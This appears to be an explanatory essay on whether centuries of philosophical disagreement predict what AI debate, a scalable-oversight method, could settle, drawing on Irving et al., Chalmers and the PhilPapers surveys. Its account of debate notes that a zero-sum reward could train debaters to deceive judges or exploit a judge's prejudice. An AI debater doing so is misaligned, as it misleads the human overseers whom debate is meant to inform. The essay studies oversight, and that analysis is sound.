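# Human Philosophy and AI Debate: Whether Centuries of Disagreement Predict What Strong AI Debaters Could Settle

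## The two processes being compared

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person, a group or another model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* as a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

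Philosophy, like AI debate, involves arguing for and against answers. Philosophers have disputed for centuries whether people have free will, whether a god exists and what makes an act wrong, and they still disagree on most questions of that size. A debate between strong AI systems on the same questions, held before a human judge, could produce a verdict within an hour. Whether anyone should trust that verdict depends partly on how well the human record predicts what AI debate can settle, which depends on how similar the two processes are.

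### How AI debate works

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater has won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

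In this version, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. For a disputed question, the case of interest is when their answers differ. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could be instructed to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing".

Their example is a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has followed only one of many possible lines of argument, on the theory that strong debaters will have picked the one that matters. The judge has to recognise that the passport service is relevant once a debater mentions it, but does not need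 to know about it beforehand.

Debaters learn by self-play, the method behind the strongest programs for Go and chess. One model argues both sides, and training reinforces whatever wins. Because the model plays itself, its opponent is easy to beat at first and improves as the model does. People cannot read every one of these debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of them. After training, a user can skip the debate by stopping after the second step and taking the system's answer, because the training debates have already shaped which answers the system gives. A "verdict" can therefore reach a reader either as a judge's decision on a transcript or as a bare answer from a system trained this way, which gives the reader much less to inspect than a transcript does.

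The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater who defends a false answer will lose to an equally able opponent who exposes it. Telling the truth as convincingly as possible is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. If the claim is false, the same reward trains the model to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

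In their own small experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judging program that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them. The experimenters could check the verdict against a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the debate. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They left moral questions with a biased judge to future experiments.

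Most later work has studied questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent on claims about science and technology. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, but excluded questions involving value judgements. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is an exception, because it tests subjective questions, where even the debaters have no ground truth. It therefore uses a definition of "lie" that does not require the statement to be false. Applying the central bet to philosophy means extrapolating from questions whose answers someone could look up.

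### Human philosophy in the same terms

Philosophy has many debaters, all volunteers who choose their own questions and sides. LSE's abstract for *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a talk on the state of the discipline, describes a field that resembles a mature science, with specialists who break big questions into ever smaller ones and publish on them by the thousand.

Philosophical disputes have no outside judge. A philosopher's readers are mostly other philosophers, who have positions of their own and, according to the LSE abstract, are notoriously unwilling to defer to one another's published findings. Referees decide whether a journal should print a paper, not whether its conclusion is true. The closest human parallel to the judge in an AI debate is imaginary. Peter van Inwagen, in *The Problem of Evil*, counts a philosophical argument as successful if its proponent would win an ideal debate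 by convincing an audience of "ideal agnostics", people with no prior leaning towards either answer. Real judges of AI debates, by contrast, already have opinions when they start.

The rewards also differ. Philosophers advance their careers through publication and reputation. A clever new objection can earn them both, whichever side it helps, and one philosopher can gain without another losing.

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to an endless game of debate, in which people keep proposing arguments and counterarguments while trying to judge the ones already made. In mathematics, a proof ends the dispute, perhaps after a few further exchanges about flaws in it. Dai suggests that in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every problem. He also compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its output any number of times. Such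 a machine may well settle on the right answer eventually, but someone looking at its output at a given moment cannot tell whether it has.

AI debate always ends because it limits the number of statements, but reaching that limit doesn't show that the debaters have nothing left to say. Irving and colleagues propose checking this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still swinging the judge to the other side when the debate reaches its limit, the question remains unsettled even though the debate has a winner.

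### The pessimistic inference

Convergence means growing agreement among informed inquirers. It is convergence on the truth only if what they agree on is true. The case against expecting much from AI debate in philosophy is short and uses the idea of convergence.

1. Philosophers have argued about the big questions for centuries, and their arguing has not produced convergence.
2. AI debate is more arguing.
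3. Where long arguing has not produced convergence, more arguing will not produce it.
4. So AI debate will not produce convergence on the big questions either.

The first premise has critics. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), the paper that accompanies the LSE talk, accepts it but cites more optimistic accounts of philosophical progress by Stoljar, Frances and Cappelen. Still, the inference depends on the premise only for the big questions, where the lack of agreement is hard to deny.

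The third premise, which people usually leave unstated, is an induction from the past, and recent history gives it some support. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* observes that academic philosophy has adopted a scientific model of inquiry and greatly increased its output over the long term, yet has still not converged on the big questions. According to the LSE abstract, most publications even seem to increase disagreement. But the growth in output did not give the discipline an impartial judge or a final round. It is evidence against expecting more of the same process to settle these questions, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise, which treats AI debate as more of that process.

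Every AI debate ends in a verdict, so a failure to converge would have to appear in other ways. Two judges might read the same transcript and disagree, or an extra round might reverse the result. Debates could also converge on a falsehood, which is harder to notice. A thousand debates before the same judge could all end the same way because the winning side exploits the same prejudice each time. This would be a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction, so running more debates before that judge would not remove it.

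It may be wrong to demand full agreement. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper on the human side of debate, expects people to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even after reflection has removed their biases and gaps in knowledge. Irving and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a debater win by showing that the question is too hard to answer with confidence. The opponent may contest that claim, because the procedure would be useless if a debater could always win by pleading ignorance.

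### When a difference matters

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. AI debate differs from human philosophy in dozens of ways, but most are irrelevant here. A difference matters only if it changes something that kept philosophers from settling their disagreements.

Whether the speed of AI debaters matters depends on why philosophers disagree. Greater speed weakens the pessimistic inference if philosophers disagree for lack of time, but not if they disagree because they start from different convictions. Similarly, if ten people search a field for a lost ring and do not find it, sending a hundred would help if the ten could not cover the ground, but not if the ring is in the next field.

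Removing one cause of disagreement may not settle a dispute. If a shortage of labour and a clash of convictions would each keep it open, unlimited labour alone will not close it. Some differences between the two processes also count against AI debate. A reward for winning gives a debater a reason to mislead that a philosopher, who can publish without beating anybody, may lack. Even a real difference in AI debate's favour only removes a reason to expect it to fail. Anyone who expects it to succeed still needs separate evidence.

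### One question, both processes

A couple knows that any child they conceive will have a life barely worth living. Pain and illness will fill most of it, but the good will slightly outweigh the bad. Is it wrong for them to have a child?

In an AI debate, one debater argues that the parents act wrongly and the other that they do not. The first begins with the suffering that the parents knowingly bring about. The second replies that the child's life, as described, is worth having and that the child could not have had a different one, so the parents have harmed nobody. The first then argues that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. It gives the example of a woman who could recover from an illness in two months and then conceive a healthy child. It says she does wrong if she refuses to wait, even though the healthy child would have been a different person. The second accepts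 the example but denies that it applies, because the couple, unlike the woman, could not have a better-off child by waiting. The debate then reaches its limit, and the judge gives the win to the second debater.

The holiday debate depended on how long a passport takes, which anyone can look up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists some checkable facts among the conditions for a useful debate experiment, and gives the example of a coin that the judge never sees, where no amount of argument will help. The judge of the couple's case can check a few things, such as whether each reply meets the one before it and whether a debater has contradicted itself. But the result depends on whether an act can be wrong when it has no victim and no better alternative, and on that question the judge has little to consult except personal conviction. Another judge with the opposite conviction could have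 read the same words and picked the first debater. Nobody could then check the two verdicts against a ground truth, because none is available.

Philosophers make the same moves over many books and papers. Derek Parfit examined choices of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, and others have been responding to him ever since. A reader who dislikes the second debater's conclusion can reject one of the premises and accept what follows from rejecting it. Another may object that the question fails to separate what is wrong from what is merely regrettable. A philosopher who abandons a bad answer or a badly framed question may have done the most useful work in the dispute, but the rules of AI debate discourage this because a debater who changes its answer halfway through loses.

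AI debaters could get through these exchanges in minutes. That speed is an important difference from human philosophy if the couple's case is still open because nobody has yet found the decisive reply. But if it is open because people disagree about whether victimless acts can be wrong, the debate would mainly reveal what the judge already thought.

### What to ask before trusting a verdict

A reader given such a verdict first needs to find out what went wrong in the human case, because that determines which features of AI debate are relevant.

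1. Why have philosophers failed to converge on this question?
2. Would more labour, more speed or a fuller search for counterarguments remove that cause?
3. Does the reward lead the debaters towards true answers, or only towards winning ones?
4. Are the debaters independent enough for one to catch the other's mistakes?
5. When one side is right, does that side usually win?
6. Can this judge recognise the better case on a question of this kind, and if not, would a different judge or a panel do better?
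7. How has the same procedure, with the same sort of judge, performed on comparable questions where somebody knew the answer?

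## Find out why philosophy has not converged

The first premise of the pessimistic inference is that centuries of argument have not produced convergence on the big questions. This premise has several versions, and the evidence supports some better than others. The reasons for the disagreement also differ from question to question.

### What exactly has not happened

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers denies that there has been "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy". He defines nearly every word of this thesis.

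- The big questions of a period are those that philosophers of the time would have listed as big, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether people have free will. He counts the questions that were big when the period began, because a question that is still big today is big partly because people disagree about it.
- Collective convergence is a rise in agreement across the whole profession. A single philosopher or school may have found the truth, but that does not count if everyone else remained unconvinced.
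- Convergence is large if it matches what the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology) achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

Chalmers leaves open how to measure agreement, but suggests a version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the amount of disagreement between pairs of respondents, and Dₑ is the amount that chance alone would produce. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the answers are no more alike than expected by chance. Convergence is roughly the rise in alpha over a period.

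The argument for the thesis has two premises. The first is that philosophers have converged less on answers to the big questions than hard scientists have. The second is that, if so, philosophers have also converged less on the correct answers. The second premise could be false if scientists had converged on errors while philosophers slowly approached the truth, but Chalmers considers that unlikely.

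As historical evidence, he compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, and have partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not universally agreed on an answer to any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is suggestive, but each list is one person's choice, and Hilbert presumably favoured problems he thought a proof could settle.

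Peter van Inwagen makes a stronger claim, in a passage that Chalmers quotes: "Disagreement in philosophy is pervasive and irresoluble." He finds almost no thesis on which philosophers agree, and the few exceptions he allows are negative, such as that formalism is not the right philosophy of mathematics. He concedes that physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject, but says they have a large body of settled theory behind it. By calling philosophical disagreement irresoluble, van Inwagen also predicts that it will not be resolved, whereas Chalmers's thesis covers only the past. Chalmers thinks philosophers may yet answer the big questions. The evidence below supports Chalmers's claim about the past much better than van Inwagen's claim about the future.

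### How philosophers divide

The PhilPapers surveys are the best evidence of what philosophers now believe. In 2009, the organisers put 30 multiple-choice questions to philosophers in 99 leading departments, most of them in the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers in this group replied (47 per cent). They caution that those who replied may differ from those who did not.

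The 2020 survey had 100 questions and a target group of 7,685 philosophers from around the world, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. For comparison with 2009, the organisers also selected 100 departments by similar criteria, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 per cent) took part. The table compares their answers with those from 2009. Each figure is the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards that answer and no other.

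| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 | Nearest rival in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and we can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% | Scepticism, 4.3% |
| Is there a god? | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | Theism, 12.5% |
| Do people have free will? | Compatibilism: yes, even if earlier causes determine every act | 59.1% | 62.8% | Libertarianism: yes, but only because they do not, 12.8% |
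| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% | Non-physicalism, 25.8% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | Moral anti-realism, 25.8% |
| What makes acts right? | Deontology, which centres on duties | 25.9% | 22.5% | Consequentialism, which centres on outcomes, 21.3% |

Only the external world comes close to consensus. On what makes acts right, no theory reached 26 per cent in either year.

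Support for the leading answers also changed very little. Five of the six gained between 0.9 and 3.7 percentage points in eleven years. If support for physicalism kept growing at the same pace, it would take about 400 years to reach 90 per cent. These gains may not be real, because the response rate fell and different people may have replied. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the relative support for most answers shifted by less than two points.

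The level of agreement also depends on who is asked. In the full 2020 sample, 66.9 per cent favoured atheism and 51.9 per cent favoured physicalism, both lower than in the leading departments. Among respondents who chose a side on the existence of a god, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to choose that specialism, or studying it may change people's minds. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a reader cannot simply defer to the specialists.

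Two surveys eleven years apart show a great deal about current disagreement but little about change over centuries. To test his thesis properly, Chalmers would want similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, with matching ones for the sciences, but nobody conducted them.

### What the optimists reply

Many philosophers think their subject has made progress. Keren notes in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that 41.7 per cent of respondents in 2020 thought philosophy had made a lot of progress and 46.6 per cent thought it had made a little.

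Some of the optimism rests on smaller questions. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge was justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then described cases in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Russell had earlier given a similar example of a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Chalmers cites the rejection of the old definition as an example of large convergence. But this standard example of a settled question is less settled than its reputation suggests, even if some philosophers who keep the definition may understand "justified" strictly enough to exclude the lucky cases. In 2020, of the about one thousand philosophers who answered a question about the definition, 23.6 per cent still accepted it or leaned towards it.

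Agreement of this kind is also mostly about which views are wrong. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most suggestions were arguments against a specific view. A good counterexample can refute a general definition without establishing a better one.

Daniel Stoljar, a leading optimist, defends philosophy's record on the big questions too. Keren quotes him as claiming "considerable convergence on how to answer the earlier big questions". On his view, today's disputes are mostly about new questions. Chalmers also counts only the questions that were big at the start of a period, so he and Stoljar disagree about the historical facts. Who is right depends largely on whether "Is the mind physical?" is the question Descartes asked in the seventeenth century or a successor to it.

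Keren accepts for the sake of argument that convergence is rare, but denies that it is the right measure of progress. Keren argues that philosophy's main goal, if it has one, is to understand philosophical problems, and that people can understand a problem better without agreeing on its answer. They can also know an answer without understanding it, for example by hearing it from a reliable authority. If understanding is the goal, even a correct verdict from an AI debate is worth little on its own, and the transcript may be worth more. But the pessimistic inference is about agreement, so Keren's reply does not affect its first premise.

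According to Chalmers, the most popular explanation among philosophers is that questions stop being counted as philosophy once people learn how to answer them. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy as people developed better ways of answering their questions. The questions that remain are a biased sample, because they are the ones that argument has not settled. Philosophy would therefore be full of unsettled questions even if philosophers were good at answering them.

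Chalmers thinks this explanation is true but incomplete. Psychology became a separate science without settling how the mind relates to the body, so a new discipline may leave the original question unanswered. The explanation also does not account for why these particular questions stayed in philosophy. It does show that judging inquiry in general by the remaining questions underestimates it. But the new disciplines succeeded largely through experiments, measurement and formal proof, while AI debate adds more argument, which has not settled the remaining questions.

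### Four kinds of explanation

Chalmers considers seven explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right. He compares the problem to a lock and a key. A full explanation would describe both what is special about philosophical questions (the lock) and what is wrong with human minds or institutions (the key). A different kind of reasoner might do better if the fault lies in human minds or institutions, but AI debaters will struggle too if the questions would be hard for anyone.

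One of his explanations, that solved questions leave philosophy, is a selection effect. The others fall into four groups by what hinders agreement: poor working conditions, faults of judgement that people share, premise denial, and the lack of an answer to find.

#### Poor working conditions

Too few philosophers may have worked on a question, or all of them may have missed the decisive objection. Their incentives may also be bad. Chalmers mentions the hypothesis that philosophy rewards disagreement more than the sciences do. These explanations are most plausible for narrow technical questions that one careful derivation could settle, such as whether a particular version of utilitarianism is consistent.

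Social factors and careless work are less plausible explanations for disagreement on the big questions. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that social factors alone explain why the Human Genome Project produced agreement and work on the mind–body problem did not. He also observes that the best philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the rest. If careless work were the main cause, the most careful philosophers should disagree less.

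#### Faults shared by human judgement

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, blames philosophy's lack of convergence on myside bias, the tendency to gather and assess evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. She describes a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents the second. Later research suggests that intelligence does not protect against this bias.

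Everyone has this bias, but it can push people in different directions. People who begin with different convictions tend to keep them, so they keep disagreeing. If most people begin with the same conviction, the bias produces agreement, whether or not the conviction is true.

Smith uses Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why such agreement may be worthless. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. Myside bias makes a philosopher's chance of being right depend heavily on whether their initial view was correct, and there is usually no independent way to check that.

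Scientists have the same bias and still converge, so bias cannot be the whole explanation. Smith suggests that bias has more influence in philosophy because data rarely settle the question and philosophers disagree even about what counts as evidence. For example, some accept intuitions about imaginary cases, while others distrust them. A judge in an AI debate about ethics faces the same difficulty.

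One sign of bias is that opinions follow training. Smith cites G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his peers at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on meaning, and synthetic truths, which depend on the world, while most of his generation at Harvard did not. Both groups could read the same arguments. Smith thinks bias is most dangerous on concrete questions with wide implications, such as how to live, because people often have strong opinions about them before they study philosophy.

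Van Inwagen and Colin McGinn suspect that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. As Chalmers reports the argument, van Inwagen thinks that humans have made too little progress to be far above the necessary level of intelligence, and that it would be a coincidence if they were only just above it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the same could be true of philosophy. If van Inwagen is right, more intelligent debaters might find the answers, but a human judge might not be able to recognise them.

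#### Premise denial

Premise denial means avoiding an argument's conclusion by rejecting one of its premises and accepting the drawbacks. Chalmers calls an argument decisive if its community thinks each of its premises and inferences is undeniable or could be denied only with enormous drawbacks. Mathematicians can start from axioms, and chemists from observations that others have repeated. Philosophers can use these too, but they need further premises to reach a conclusion about free will or morality, and an opponent can usually deny one of those with few drawbacks. Someone who is sure that the conclusion is false can infer that one of the premises is false.

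As a result, arguments often lead philosophers to refine their views rather than give them up. Supporters of a view learn which version of it to abandon and what else they must accept to defend the next one, so the disagreement over the general view continues.

Chalmers admits that premise denial is a fairly shallow explanation. People who are biased or in a hurry also deny premises, so it helps explain a disagreement only if the disagreement would continue after people had studied the known objections and corrected for their biases. The best evidence is a dispute where the sides agree about which premise divides them, and further work makes their positions more sophisticated without bringing them together.

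#### No answer to find

In a merely verbal dispute, the two sides use a key word differently, and each is right in its own sense. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are common in philosophy, although clarifying the words often reveals a real disagreement.

Anti-realism about a subject is the view that it contains no objective truths. If there are no objective moral truths, for example, moral opinion has nothing to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy for anti-realism about ethics, but points out that it doesn't explain why philosophers have not converged on whether moral realism is true, since moral anti-realism does not imply that this question has no answer.

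Disagreement alone is weak evidence for anti-realism, because all the other explanations predict disagreement too. Stronger evidence would be a dispute that continues among people who know all the relevant facts, use words in the same way and reason without error. Even that dispute might be premise denial, with one side wrong. A reader need not always decide between anti-realism and premise denial, because in both cases the verdict of an AI debate will probably follow the judge's convictions, although under premise denial those convictions can be mistaken.

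The table sets out what to look for and what to expect.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Prediction for AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor working conditions | Important arguments that few people have examined; new objections that quickly change many minds | Debaters find decisive points that philosophers missed, and judges with opposite starting views reach the same verdict |
| Faults shared by human judgement | Opinions that follow training; people who rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion; answers that change with the order of the questions | Verdicts follow the judge's existing opinions, and more debates before similar judges repeat the same errors |
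| Premise denial | Agreement about which premise divides the sides; rival views that become more refined but keep their supporters | Debates soon reach the disputed premise and then make little progress, so the verdict depends on whether the judge accepts it |
| No answer to find, because the dispute is verbal | Disagreement that disappears when both sides stop using the disputed word | Verdicts change with the definition in the question |
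| No answer to find, because anti-realism is true | Independent reasons to doubt that the subject has objective truths; disagreement that survives full information and good reasoning | Verdicts reflect the judge's attitudes, and there is no objective truth for them to match |

These predictions offer a partial test. If judges who began with opposite opinions read the same transcript and reach the same verdict, poor working conditions become a more likely explanation for the earlier disagreement. But the same misleading argument may have persuaded them all.

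Some questions do not fit neatly into any of the groups because they depend on an unknown fact. Chalmers includes ignorance of empirical facts among the reasons people may fail to find philosophical truths. Debaters can identify which fact is missing but cannot discover it by arguing.

### Diagnose each question separately

People often make the mistake of applying one good explanation to every question. Someone who notices that the free will debate is partly verbal may conclude that all philosophy is a quarrel about words. The surveys make this mistake easier to make, because disputes with different causes can produce similar results. In 2009, for example, 59 per cent of respondents favoured compatibilism about free will, and 57 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind.

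#### Free will

Suppose a man takes a bribe in a world where earlier causes determine every event. A compatibilist and an opponent can agree that he knew what he was doing, that nobody forced him and that he would have refused if he had wanted to. They can also agree that, given exactly the same past and laws of nature, he would always take the bribe. The compatibilist calls his choice free and the opponent does not, but if they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is verbal.

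The two philosophers may still disagree about whether the man deserves to suffer for what he did, even if punishing him would do no good, and defining "free" will not help them. The opponent may argue that nobody deserves to suffer for an act that earlier causes made inevitable. The compatibilist can deny this premise and say that acting on one's own reasons is enough to deserve it. The dispute is therefore partly verbal and partly a case of premise denial, and anti-realists would add that the moral part has no objective answer.

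A debater could easily win an AI debate on "Do people have free will?" by persuading the judge to accept its definition of free will. Asking whether people deserve punishment would avoid that problem, but the verdict would still depend on the judge's moral convictions.

#### The mind and the body

Chalmers finds it quite implausible that the dispute over the mind–body problem is purely verbal. Two philosophers can be talking about the same feeling when they discuss pain, and still disagree about whether it is a physical process after they have clarified their words.

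A well-known argument against physicalism involves zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience.

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

In 2009, 16 per cent of respondents said zombies were inconceivable, which means rejecting premise 1. Another 36 per cent said zombies were conceivable but impossible, which means rejecting premise 2. Only 23 per cent thought zombies were possible. In the comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 13, 37 and 20 per cent. Physicalists can deny either premise, and eleven more years of argument hardly changed how philosophers divided.

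Existing convictions may help keep the dispute over physicalism open. Chalmers has the impression that his arguments against physicalism changed fewer minds than his case, with Andy Clark, for the extended mind, the view that objects such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. Few people had firm opinions about the extended mind beforehand. In 2020, 51 per cent of those who answered a question about it accepted the view or leaned towards it, while 37 per cent leaned against it.

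An AI debate about physicalism could reach premise 2, the step from what is conceivable to what is possible, within a few exchanges. The verdict would then be informative only if the debaters gave the judge a new reason to accept or reject that step. Otherwise the judge would have to rely on the same intuitions that already divide philosophers.

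## Ask whether more labour and more speed would help

A single debate about physicalism probably won't give the judge a new reason to accept or reject the disputed premise, because philosophers have been looking for one for decades. A very large number of fast debaters might find one. How likely that is depends on what has kept the question open and on how much philosophical work goes faster with more workers.

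### The case for scale

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, argues that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people can do it by thought alone. The post's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand pounds. A very reliable predictor has put a million pounds in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. People can work out what the player should do without a laboratory, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Once AI systems can reason well and in great numbers, the need for physical experiments should slow the sciences more than philosophy.

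This argument is about pace, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim it shows that AI systems will be good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and predicts that systems only somewhat better than the best philosophers would probably still be far from converging.

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think AI tools could add to philosophy on a scale similar to writing's. If every book, article and notebook vanished overnight, philosophers would lose much of what earlier ones had worked out. Some AI tools would find and summarise literature, or answer as a particular philosopher might. Others would map how positions support one another, translate arguments into formal logic, or derive the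 consequences of thousands of propositions at once.

Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers with these tools would be better at finding alternatives to their views, spotting errors and constructing arguments, and so more likely to reach true beliefs. The second step is almost true by definition, because they largely measure an error in reasoning by how far it leads to falsehood. It is unclear whether a tool can recognise such errors when the two sides disagree about what counts as one. The comparison with writing also gives some reason for doubt, because philosophers have had writing since before Plato, and it has improved their arguments without bringing agreement on the big questions.

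### How long would it take to match the past?

A rough estimate shows how quickly AI systems could match the labour of the whole philosophical tradition. It rests on five assumptions.

- Philosophy has lasted 2,400 years, roughly since Plato.
- On average, the equivalent of 2,000 people worked on it full time. This is a guess. The 2020 PhilPapers survey had a target group of 7,685 philosophers, which is only part of today's profession, but most earlier centuries had far fewer.
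- 30,000 AI agents work on philosophy without stopping. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about that many agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026.
- Each agent does ten times as much philosophy in a year as a full-time philosopher. This is another guess. An agent that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times the 1,800 or so that a person might work, so it would have to think only about twice as fast.
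- The agents' work is as good as the philosophers'.

The past total is then 2,000 × 2,400 = 4.8 million philosopher-years. If each of the 30,000 agents did the work of ten philosophers, they would add 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 philosopher-years every year and match the past total in 16 years. If each did the work of fifty philosophers instead of ten, they would need 3.2 years. The table gives results for other values of the two guesses.

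| Average number of philosophers | Past total (philosopher-years) | Agents equal a philosopher's yearly output | Ten times the output | Fifty times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 million | 40 years | 4 years | 10 months |
| 2,000 | 4.8 million | 160 years | 16 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 24 million | 800 years | 80 years | 16 years |

With ten times as many agents, each of these times would be a tenth as long. Matching the labour spent on a single question would also take much less time than matching all of philosophy. If free will has taken up 2 per cent of all philosophical labour, the agents in the main estimate would match the work on free will in under four months.

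The assumption about quality is the weakest. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. A thousand undergraduate essays on free will may contain nothing that professionals haven't already considered. If the agents are copies of one model, they may also keep producing the same ideas.

These totals describe an enormous research programme, but a reader usually has the verdict of only one debate. At the fastest rate in the table, an agent does about ten hours of a philosopher's work in one hour. Two agents who debate for an hour therefore do about 20 hours of work, or half a working week for one philosopher. The verdict draws on more labour than that only if the debaters used earlier work, such as the debates in their training.

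### Why the total overstates the gain

Measured in philosopher-years, 30,000 agents working at ten times human speed are equal to 300,000 working at human speed. But the faster group would get through a chain of arguments much sooner, because nobody can answer an objection before someone has raised it. If a dispute took 200 years because each reply depended on the one before, extra agents would not shorten it. Agents ten times as fast could get through it in 20 years, and perhaps much sooner, since a good part of the 200 years was spent waiting for people to publish and for others to read their work.

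Human judges cause a similar delay. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose arguing takes 90 per cent of the time and judging takes the other 10. If the debaters become fifty times faster and the judge does not, the whole process becomes only about 8.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast debaters could not make it more than ten times faster. Anthropic has had this problem in programming, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

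Estimates of what faster labour achieves vary widely even in AI research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double in pace if staff worked about five times as fast. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that seems to put the required speedup nearer 40 times. AI researchers have to wait for experiments to run, so less of the speedup may be lost in philosophy.

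Returns may also fall as arguments start to repeat, though how fast is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of total labour adds the same amount of insight. If the agents matched all past labour, they would add only one doubling. The second doubling would take twice as long as the first, and the third four times as long, so three doublings would take about 22 years even at the fastest rate. The profession's output has grown in the past without bringing convergence, which fits this assumption. But the assumption would be too pessimistic if the agents were better than past philosophers as well as more numerous, because one good new idea can add more insight than a century of commentary.

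### What if the methods are unsuitable?

More labour would achieve nothing if philosophers are using the wrong methods. According to philosophical primitivism, their present methods cannot succeed, however long or skilfully they use them, and philosophy today is something like science before it had scientific methods. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, sets out this view through a thought experiment about two communities, each of which has thousands of philosophers at any one time and lasts for centuries or even millennia.

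In the convergent community, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions and argues about the details. For instance, almost all of them might think that morality is entirely about maximising pleasure, but disagree over which version of that view is best. In the divergent community, philosophers defend nearly every possible answer, and each generation overturns whatever the last one had begun to accept. Many philosophers would expect an ideal community to look more like the convergent one. Helton has the intuition that something has gone wrong in the convergent community, even supposing that nobody suppresses dissent and that its members reached their views through compelling arguments.

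Helton considers two explanations. The first is that the intuition is right, and lasting agreement on the core questions is a sign that a large philosophical community is defective in some way. The second is primitivism, the view that philosophers' present methods are the wrong ones. In that case the intuition would be wrong, but she suggests primitivism would explain why it is so hard to imagine philosophers reaching agreement for good reasons with improved versions of those methods. She points out that greater sophistication has often produced new ways to disagree. For example, when philosophers stepped back to examine their dispute about the nature of truth, some added the position that several accounts of truth are correct. Helton finds primitivism so unappealing that she prefers the first explanation.

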